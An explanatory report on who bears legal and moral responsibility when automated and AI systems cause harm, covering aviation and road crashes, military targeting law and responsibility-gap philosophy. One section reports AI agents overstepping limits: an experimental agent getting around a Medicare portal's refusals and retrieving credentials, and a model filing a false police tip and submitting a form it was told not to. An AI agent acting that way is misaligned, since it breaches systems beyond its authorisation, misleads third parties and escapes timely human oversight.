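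The repair was also simple. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree, and pilots can always overpower it. If a sensor gave a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 flights, a fleet making 2,000 flights a day would have one every 50 days on average. If the two sensors failed independently, both would be wrong on only one flight in 10 billion. Their failures may not be independent, however, since ice or a bad batch of parts could affect both.

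Checking an AI model with a second copy of itself would be a poor substitute for a second sensor, because both copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Unlike with MCAS, engineers might also find no single faulty rule to correct, because a model's behaviour comes from training.

### Deaths and losses so far

By early December 2026, no publicly known investigation had traced a large civilian disaster to AI. The best-documented deaths involving AI occurred one at a time in road crashes.

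In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would move into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias.

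In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida reached for a dropped phone, and the car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, though the accident was no larger than an ordinary car crash.

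In medicine, errors by a program used in hundreds of hospitals could in principle cause more deaths than a plane crash without being recognised as a disaster. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. The study did not measure whether anyone died as a result. That would be hard to find out, because many sepsis patients die even with good care, and a death after a missed warning looks like any other.

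Conventional systems caused the best-known large, sudden failures in power and finance. In April 2025 most of Spain and Portugal lost electricity when rising voltages made one generator after another disconnect in about half a minute. This was an example of the tight coupling Perrow described, and investigators did not attribute the blackout to AI. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update reactivated old code. That code followed fixed rules, as did the programs in the 2010 market crash.

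### What AI agents have done

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, usually without a person approving each one. Without that approval, a commander or doctor loses the chance to reject bad advice.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and login credentials, and wrote files. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports this from the company's statement, which adds that the model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

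Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused some of the agent's requests and the agent had worked around the refusals. The portal held national totals and no patients' medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's records. Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

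The breach took much longer to discover than to commit. The government's systems did not detect it. OpenAI noticed it in mid-August while reviewing its models' earlier activity, and told Australia on 10 September in a message to a general email address.

The second incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July 2026, it was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it "may have information regarding this case" and remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

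Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, this is a clear case of badly chosen instructions, since Claude did roughly what they allowed and the result was a false statement to the police.

The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the site would catch another false tip. Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

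In another of Anthropic's tests, Haiku was told to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to be ready made much the same mistake by expecting another step before they fired, and a pilot died.

None of these incidents was a disaster, and others were more serious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a cyberattack by two of the company's models on the AI start-up Hugging Face as the most severe event the company had seen, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). A statistics portal is also very different from the controls of a power station, which operators try to keep off the public internet. The incidents show that an agent can break into a system while pursuing a harmless goal, and that its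 developer may not notice for weeks. An agent with access to a hospital's drug orders or a bank's payments could do much more damage in that time.

### Civilian and military safeguards

Civilian systems are usually easier to test than military ones, because a car company can record millions of miles of ordinary driving but an army cannot rehearse a war against a real enemy. Airliners also need approval from an outside regulator, although the FAA had delegated much of that work on the MAX to Boeing. General-purpose AI agents have had no comparable approval process. Both the Medicare breach and the false tip happened while companies were training or testing models on the live internet, which put outsiders at risk without their agreement. The Pentagon did the same to people in Somalia when it first tried Maven there, with far more at stake. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for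 its internal evaluations.

The difference is greater after an accident. Airliners carry flight recorders, and independent investigators publish what they find so that other airlines can avoid the same fault. Indonesia released its full report on the Lion Air crash within a year. The Pentagon was investigating its own strike on Minab, and had still not given the causes almost nine months later.

AI companies are more like the Pentagon than the airlines, in that they investigate their own models and hold most of the records. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they could choose whether to report a breach by one of their agents, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia plans such a law for 2027. American officials said in October 2026 that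 they now required companies to notify those affected, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence, but only if the agent leaves traces in public. The research lab Transluce, for example, discovered an attempted hack of a US Department of Education website by agents that seemed to come from OpenAI.

Liability gives civilian companies a financial reason to be careful. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and victims' families could also sue it. Families in Minab cannot sue the US government in the same way, because US law protects it from most lawsuits over combat. Liability for AI agents is less settled. In TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI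 researcher in Sydney, said of the Medicare breach that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". Australian police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Australian government is considering making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

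Finally, armies face an adversary who tries to deceive them. Soldiers hide their identity and position and imitate harmless things, whereas airliners broadcast theirs so that others can avoid them. Fraudsters and hackers do target civilian software, but sepsis programs and self-driving cars mostly deal with people who aren't trying to fool them.

An adversary also makes it harder to stop using a faulty system. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the United States kept it on the ground for 20 months. Airlines lost money, but passengers could take other planes. A commander who suspects a fault in an air-defence system may have no replacement, and switching it off could let the next real missile through.

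## Who can be convicted when no one meant the harm?

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing paid to settle a criminal charge, and a Florida jury made Tesla pay for a death nobody intended. International criminal courts, by contrast, try individuals, not companies or governments, and can usually convict them only of harm they intended or knew would follow. If a dozen people each make a small careless mistake and a missile hits a school as a result, the attack may be illegal even though none of them committed a crime.

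### Intent, knowledge and risk

*Mens rea* is the legal term for the state of mind that a crime requires. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), the general rule is Article 30 of the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute. Prosecutors must prove both intent and knowledge, which means showing that the accused:

- meant to do the act, such as firing a missile;
- meant to cause the result, or was aware that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events"; and
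- knew the relevant circumstances, such as that the building was a school.

An officer who bombs a school, believing it is a barracks, intends to destroy the building but does not know that it is a school. That lack of knowledge is enough for an acquittal. The belief does not have to be reasonable, though judges are less likely to accept that anyone sincerely held an absurd one.

In 2014, ICC judges read the words "in the ordinary course of events" narrowly in the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. They held that a person must be virtually certain that the result will follow. They still convicted Katanga as an accessory because the attackers had set out to kill civilians. In most careless targeting, no one is virtually certain that the harm will follow.

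Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, uses a wider standard than the Rome Statute because it covers attacks carried out "wilfully". Bo explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that lawyers have interpreted this word to include recklessness, which the Statute excludes. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Statute covers a person who foresees a risk and consciously accepts it.

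The table applies both standards to an officer who approves a strike on a school:

| The officer's state of mind | Rome Statute, after Katanga | "Wilfully" in Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hit the school | Guilty | Guilty |
| Is virtually certain that it is a school | Guilty | Guilty |
| Sees a substantial risk that it is a school and goes ahead | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
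| Never thinks of the risk, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Checks properly and is still deceived | Not guilty | Not guilty |

An officer who never thinks of the risk may well have broken the duty to take precautions, but breaking that duty is not a crime in itself. Rona (2026), who helped draft the document that defines the Rome Statute's crimes, recalls in *The Iranian School Strike* that the Statute's drafters deliberately left such breaches out because they thought the duty too vague to justify criminal punishment.

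### What a commander answers for

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to offer a way round this problem, because judges can use it to convict a military commander who only "should have known" about a crime. Under this rule, called command responsibility, prosecutors must prove that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
2. the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
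3. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or have it punished; and
4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

So someone under the commander must have committed a crime, with the state of mind that crime requires. If the analyst, the lawyer and the missile crew all sincerely believed that the school was a barracks, no subordinate has committed a crime for which the commander could be held responsible, however careless the commander was. Software cannot be the guilty subordinate, because it has no state of mind.

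The commander's carelessness may also be hard to prove. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in Bosnia. Its appeal judges required proof that information actually available to him had put him on notice of crimes. The ICC's wording is broader, but an autonomous system may act so fast that a commander has no warning before the harm is done.

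### Does AI widen the gap?

Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, describes an autonomous weapon programmed to attack tanks. It attacks a bus full of civilians instead, and the operator supervising it does not step in. A prosecutor would face three difficulties.

The operator did nothing, but the treaties define these crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an action if the person had a duty to act, and Additional Protocol I obliges states to punish some failures of this kind. The Rome Statute has no such rule, and its drafters deleted one from the draft. Even where the rule exists, the operator can be convicted only if they could have stopped the weapon, and they might not have had enough time.

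The attack also doesn't quite fit the crime of attacking civilians. A weapon that cannot reliably tell buses from tanks is indiscriminate, but neither treaty makes indiscriminate attacks a separate crime. International courts have instead prosecuted them as attacks on civilians. Bo finds the fit awkward because the crime is about wanting to hit civilians, while an indiscriminate attacker usually only risks hitting them.

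Finally, the prosecutor has to show what the operator was thinking. Recklessness covers an operator who sees the risk to the bus and lets the attack continue, but not one who fails to see it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects trials to depend on whether the user could foresee and understand the risk of harm. Opaque software and fast decisions make both harder. So the people most prone to automation bias could be the hardest to convict, even under the wider standard.

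Making negligence a crime would close much of this gap but could punish the wrong people. Bo cites research which found that air accident investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Similarly, an analyst given three minutes per target could be blamed instead of the officers who set that pace.

Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, thinks critics exaggerate the problem. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), as Bo quotes it, argues that the same gap exists without AI. A soldier commits no war crime by attacking a civilian vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank", or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller thinks the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they widen it, and expects them to narrow it by misidentifying fewer targets.

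The two sides may be measuring different things. Suppose an army without AI kills civilians by mistake in 100 strikes, and somebody is reckless in 20 of them. With AI it makes 50 such mistakes, and somebody is reckless in five. The number of mistakes for which nobody can be convicted falls from 80 to 45, which supports Heller. But their share rises from 80 to 90 per cent, so a family whose relatives die in such a strike is less likely to see anyone convicted. If the army also uses AI to carry out four times as many strikes, it makes 200 mistakes, and nobody can be convicted for 180 of them.

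Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison with real figures, because armies do not publish how often their human analysts are wrong, and because most military AI works together with people, so a single mistake can have both human and technical causes. Bo also rejects the idea that the existing gap is a natural feature of war, and quotes research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can blame somebody else. The person who estimates casualties feels pressed by the commander to give a low number, and the commander believes the estimate was sound.

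Heller is right that AI did not create the gap in criminal responsibility. No one went to prison for shooting down Flight 655. But Heller's argument that the gap will shrink depends on accuracy figures that don't exist, and it was about autonomous weapons. Decision-support software adds people and steps to a strike without removing the human steps, which probably makes it harder to find one person who knew enough to be guilty. As of Bo's 2025 reply, no one had prosecuted a war crime involving an AI targeting system, so no court had tested either view.

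### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike on the Minab school went beyond negligence. Its report, published in September 2026, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard. The mission noted that it had no American replies to its requests for information.

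The mission reasoned roughly as follows. The missiles hit what they were aimed at. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. The school was clearly recognisable as civilian, and the mission found no evidence of military use. American forces had not updated their intelligence or confirmed that the building was a military objective. According to the mission, as Le Poidevin quotes it, the United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which is the definition of recklessness.

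The mission also considered what it called the "deprioritisation" of efforts to reduce civilian harm. The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission cited public statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissing binding legal obligations.

Even lawyers critical of the United States were not fully persuaded by the mission. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects its legal reasoning, although the author has no doubt that American forces committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

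One difficulty is deciding which crime to charge. Rona wrote in March that lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker does not care what it hits, whereas the missiles at Minab were aimed at a particular building. Rona thought it almost certain that the United States had failed to take proper precautions, but far from clear that this failure was an international crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) also described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

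A more serious difficulty is that the mission attributed recklessness to "the US", while a criminal court would have to establish what a particular person knew. The intelligence analyst who logged the changes to the site in 2019 knew about the building but probably had no part in the attack. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers knew in 2026 that some of the intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date, but there is no public evidence that anyone told them about this building. Together, these facts show that the United States as a whole had enough information to avoid the strike, but not that any one person did.

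A general warning might still be enough if a court considered the risk across a whole list of targets rather than for each building, but it is unclear which it would do. Suppose that 1 per cent of the records behind 1,000 targets are out of date and conceal a civilian building. A commander who knows this should expect about ten strikes on civilian buildings, and the chance of hitting none is less than one in 20,000. But the risk for any one building is only 1 per cent, which a defence lawyer would say is not substantial. Fast targeting makes this problem more important, because a commander who approves a long list can be almost certain of killing civilians by mistake without a specific reason to doubt any entry.

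Bo is more confident that prosecutors could prove the required state of mind. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo says that gross failures to verify a target are not crimes in themselves but can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures here were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the people responsible had at least accepted the risk. This inference is reasonable for someone who had looked at a recent satellite picture but much weaker for someone who had seen only the database entry, and nobody has said publicly who saw what.

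If Maven did contribute to the strike, it could complicate a trial. Bo warns that opaque software makes it harder to reconstruct who relied on what. Staff who sincerely expected Maven to flag old data would also have a better defence, since they could say they thought the data had been checked. But Bo also says that targeting platforms have functions that flag the age of data. If so, failing to use them would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Palantir reportedly added its check for inconsistent intelligence only after the strike, so it is unclear which functions staff could have used beforehand.

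The American government rejected the report. The White House said the UN's human rights body had "accomplished nothing for human rights". Trump had said in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school. That may be true, but it does not rebut an accusation of recklessness.

The United States has relied on this distinction before. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. When the military released its investigation, it said that the label of war crimes is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Just Security objected that the 120-page report contained no analysis of what intention means in law. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

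### Which courts could act?

Rona explains that the ICC has no jurisdiction over Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept the court's authority over crimes on its territory, but that would also expose Iranian officials, whom the same UN report accuses of crimes against humanity. The United States would resist, and O'Brien (2026), in *Six months into the US-Iran war, will there be any accountability*, notes that the Trump administration has already imposed sanctions on ICC officials.

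American courts could act under the US War Crimes Act, though Rona's argument for this is more ambitious. The Act covers breaches of certain articles of a 1907 treaty, one of which requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings used for religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that a school, especially in an Islamic republic, can count as such a building. If so, failing to take proper precautions would be a crime under American law even though it is not one under the Rome Statute. A defence lawyer would reply that the article lists hospitals and historic monuments but not schools, and that criminal courts should not extend the list.

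Rona sees no prospect of a prosecution under Trump. But the Act sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes that cause death, so a later administration could bring charges unless a president had pardoned those involved. Military courts could also try soldiers for neglecting their duties. American military law requires no proof that they meant any harm for this offence, but the penalties are far lighter than for a war crime.

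Courts in other countries might also act. Many states allow their courts to try war crimes committed anywhere by anyone, so American officers could be at risk if they travelled abroad. A foreign prosecutor would still need to know who approved the target and what they had seen, and the Pentagon holds that evidence.

Rona thinks the people who set policy may be easier to prosecute than those who carried out the attack. A soldier who follows an order that looks lawful has a defence. Hegseth's remarks about "stupid rules of engagement" could become evidence if prosecutors linked them to changes that led to the strike. Convicting a senior official through command responsibility would be hard, because it still requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A prosecutor would do better to charge the official for their own decisions, such as ignoring a specific warning.

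### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in July 2026 may be easier to prosecute than Minab, even though it seems closer to the popular idea of a machine choosing its victims. The operators reportedly sent the drone to the station themselves and let its software choose only which part of the station to hit. A court would therefore begin with why they sent it there.

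If the operators knew that the target was an ordinary petrol station, they intended to attack a civilian object. That is a crime even under the narrow reading of the Rome Statute, whether they or the software picked the propane tanks. If they believed that the station was supplying the Ukrainian army, it might have been a lawful target, and prosecutors would have to show that they knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The gap in the law would matter most if the operators had released the drone to search a wide area for fuel tanks and the software had found the station by itself. They would then have taken a risk with civilian lives, which the "wilfully" standard covers but the ICC's standard probably does not.

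A commander who ordered an attack on a civilian petrol station would be guilty because of that order. A commander who failed to stop the attack would be guilty only if the operators had committed a crime. Earlier strikes of the same kind would help show that the commander should have known.

**The programmer.** Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is normally guilty only if their purpose was to make it easier to commit. Writing a program that recognises propane tanks is weak evidence of that purpose, because armies also store fuel in tanks. Bo also raises the problem of causation, because a programmer may finish work years before an attack and other people decide how to use the program. A programmer who knew that the software kept picking out petrol stations, and improved it for that use, would be much more likely to be convicted.

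Russia, as a state, is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether an operator or a program made the final choice. It could argue that the station was a lawful target, but it could not use the drone's autonomy as a defence.

The wreckage is good enough evidence to raise these possibilities but not to choose between them. It can show that a drone carried a camera, a processor and a program able to recognise targets, but showing that the program was in control during the last seconds would require a surviving flight log or a recording of the video link. The direction of impact is poor evidence, since a skilled pilot might also aim for the propane. Ukraine has an interest in the outcome, but outside specialists agreed with its officials about the software's role, which makes that finding more credible. None of this shows what the operators knew about the station, which is the most important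 fact for a conviction.

Investigators have a better choice of courts in Ukraine than in Minab. Ukraine joined the ICC in 2025, and the court can try Russians for crimes committed on Ukrainian territory. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I. Ukrainian courts, unlike the ICC, can try soldiers in their absence, but a Russian drone operator is unlikely to appear in court unless Ukraine captures them.

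### Making states pay

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the international rules on state responsibility, the acts of a state's armed forces count as acts of the state. Malik and colleagues stress that this applies whether a person or an autonomous system carried out the action. A state that breaks the law must stop, make amends and, where it cannot restore what it destroyed, pay compensation. Holding a state responsible for failing to take precautions doesn't require proof that a particular officer intended harm or even saw the risk.

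On the evidence so far, this is the strongest legal claim over Minab. But victims usually cannot bring it themselves. Their government has to, and an international court can hear the case only if the other state has consented in some form. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. Seven years later, in 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting that it had broken the law. It has since ended a friendship treaty that gave Iran one of its ways to bring a case to that court.

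A state is also responsible only if it has broken international law. If its army takes every feasible precaution and the software still mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher, the state may have done nothing unlawful and owe nothing. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim money. A 2022 version of the proposal would make states pay for civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

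Claimants would have to prove that a state's attack caused the harm, but not what anyone was thinking. This would avoid most of the problems Bo describes. It would also make the dispute with Heller less important, because a state whose software reduced civilian deaths would pay less, and one that used it to carry out many more strikes could pay more. The later version is better because having to pay only for harm by autonomous weapons would give states a reason to avoid them even where they were safer, or to claim that a person had made the decision.

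The main objection to war torts is that rich states could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. The Flight 655 settlement paid $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. At the higher rate, compensation for 156 deaths in Minab would be about $47 million, which the American military spends in roughly half an hour. That sum would matter greatly to the families but would hardly deter another strike. War torts could therefore add to criminal trials but not replace them.

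States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that bomb the most have little reason to agree. Some might respond by recording fewer civilian deaths. A government could start without a treaty by promising fixed payments for civilians its own forces kill. The United States already makes condolence payments, but it decides case by case, and families have no right to them.

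## Is anyone morally to blame when a machine made the choice?

Moral blame covers far more conduct than criminal law does. An officer who approves a strike without reading the file may not have committed a crime, but the victims' families would still be right to blame the officer. Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame even morally, which they call a responsibility gap.

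### The argument of Matthias and Sparrow

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel in Germany, introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. When a machine causes harm, people normally blame the manufacturer if it didn't work as specified and the operator if it did. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* that this is fair because the manual tells operators what the machine will do, which gives them control over it. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had a real choice.

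Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this experience to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. Nobody on Earth steered it there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how they work. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept some harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

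Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war. In the paper's central example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument then runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control and foresee.
2. The designers of a weapon that learns and makes its own choices cannot control or foresee each choice.
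3. Neither can the commander who sends it out.
4. The weapon cannot take the blame either, because punishment requires suffering and a machine cannot suffer.
5. So nobody is fairly to blame for the atrocity.
6. An army should use a weapon only if someone can normally answer for the deaths it causes.
7. So an army should not use such weapons.

The word "normally" matters because Sparrow accepts that every war includes accidents that are nobody's fault. An army could make a rule that the commander always takes the blame, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair.

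Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had this problem, and compared them to artillery. An officer who fires a shell, or launches a drone that homes in on radars, accepts the risk that it will hit the wrong place. His argument concerns machines that act for reasons of their own, and even the AI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was pursuing a task people had given it.

### What commanders control

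The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that commanders lack control. Himmelreich rejects that assumption in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). *The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives a simple reason to reject it: the commander chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. Similarly, the driver of a car with worn brakes cannot control whether it will stop at a particular crossing, but can decide not to drive it.

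Sparrow anticipated this reply. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, its choice comes between the commander's order and the deaths, as a soldier's would. Commanders are not to blame for everything their soldiers do. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to answer for them.

The comparison with child soldiers seems to work against Sparrow. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) points out that when children in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, kill people, the blame clearly falls on its leader, Joseph Kony, and on the adults who armed the children and sent them out. The paper accepts that a gap in responsibility can exist elsewhere. If parents could not have foreseen that their ten-year-old would kill someone, perhaps nobody is fully responsible. But those parents did not arm the child and assign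 a mission, whereas a commander sends an autonomous weapon out to fight.

It is harder to settle what a commander could foresee. *The Start Button Problem* treats a foreseeable error as enough for blame, but the risk also has to be unreasonable. Every driver can foresee accidents, yet a careful driver whose tyre bursts is not at fault. Wood and Rebera note that using an unpredictable system can be negligent if its users can foresee that this will be dangerous. They also warn that users of an opaque system may not know which mistakes it could make, and so cannot set limits to prevent them. A commander who knows this beforehand can hardly use it as an excuse, because it is a good reason not to use the weapon near civilians.

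The Medicare breach illustrates the difference between foreseeing an outcome and foreseeing a risk. OpenAI may not have been able to predict that its agent would enter that portal, but it chose to run an experimental model on the live internet without some of its usual safeguards.

Few philosophers think today's machines can deserve blame. Engineers can switch off or retrain a faulty weapon, but they would be repairing it rather than punishing it. Sparrow adds that if a machine could suffer, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to war instead of a person.

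### How many mistakes are acceptable?

Simpson and Müller judge whether a risk is reasonable the way engineers do for a bridge. Engineers specify the loads, temperatures and earthquakes it must withstand. The driver is to blame if a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge limited to five tons, and the builder is to blame if the bridge fails because they put too much sand in the concrete. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, nobody may be to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

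Simpson and Müller argue that society could set a "tolerance level" for how reliable autonomous weapons must be. It might allow, for example, one civilian death for every 100 combatants killed. Officials would be to blame if they failed to regulate the weapons, engineers if they built weapons that fell below the standard, and commanders if they used them outside the approved conditions. Simpson and Müller accept that if all these people did their jobs, nobody would be to blame for the remaining deaths, but they deny that this makes the weapons wrong to use.

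Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapons must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. A critic could object that one country is protecting its soldiers by endangering another country's civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller reply with the example of a dam built above a village that used to flood often. The villagers now face a new danger, that the dam will burst, but they are better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

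This is a good answer as long as the amount of fighting stays the same. If safer weapons led an army to carry out many more operations, the total risk to civilians could rise. The weapons would then fail the first condition, even though they would seem to meet it if each operation were tested separately.

It is also unclear who would set the tolerance level. A medicines regulator answers to the public that takes the medicines, but the civilians at risk from a weapon mostly live in another country and have no vote. A tolerance level also shows only whether the weapon is reliable enough overall. If the limit is one civilian death per 100 combatants and the true figure is two, half of the civilian deaths are above the limit, but nobody can tell which ones. A bereaved family could blame the officials who approved a substandard weapon without knowing whether better officials would have saved their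 relative.

### Blame that many people share

Discussions of responsibility gaps often mix up three situations:

- Nobody is to blame, because everyone took proper care and people died anyway.
- Many people are each partly to blame, but nobody answers for the result.
- Someone takes the blame who deserves little or none of it.

Sparrow's argument is about cases where no one can fairly be blamed for what a machine chose. On the evidence so far, the strike on Minab is a case of shared blame. The analysts, the officials who cut the civilian-harm team and the senior officers who reportedly ignored warnings could all have acted differently, and no machine chose the school on its own. But their faults may still seem too small for the result. Failing to update a database is a minor lapse, even when about 156 people die because of it.

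One response is to blame the organisation. Devitt (2022) discusses the political scientist Neta Crawford's argument that many civilian deaths in war result from an army's rules of engagement, procedures and training, rather than from genuine accidents or a few bad soldiers. Because the army could change these practices, Crawford would hold the military itself morally responsible. Critics object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. It can still admit a fault, compensate victims and change its rules, which may help civilians in future more than one officer's remorse would. The greater danger is that officials will use the organisation's guilt to hide their own. For example, blaming the Pentagon for the pace of the first day's strikes on Iran should not excuse whoever ordered that pace.

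Another response is to name someone responsible in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. This would give the families of those killed someone to question, and that person would have a strong reason to be careful. But agreeing to answer for a death is different from being at fault for it. A general who had taken every reasonable care might owe the families an explanation or even a resignation, but treating the general as a murderer would be unjust. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports a similar worry from the philosopher John Danaher, that strict rules of this kind may not match what people think anyone deserves.

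In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" that would make it fairer to blame commanders for what a weapon does. It is modelled on documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would study a weapon in simulations, slowed down if the weapon normally acts too fast to follow, and then authorise it within written limits. They would then have some of the knowledge that Matthias thought operators of learning machines lacked. The directive would help less if the weapon did something in combat that it had never done in the simulations.

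### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the nearest operator, even if they had little control over what happened.

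The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could easily have taken all the blame. They fired the missile, but blaming only them would have left the next crew with the same poor communications and training.

An operator in a moral crumple zone may still deserve some blame. After Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault for looking at a phone, but Uber had designed the flawed software and relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

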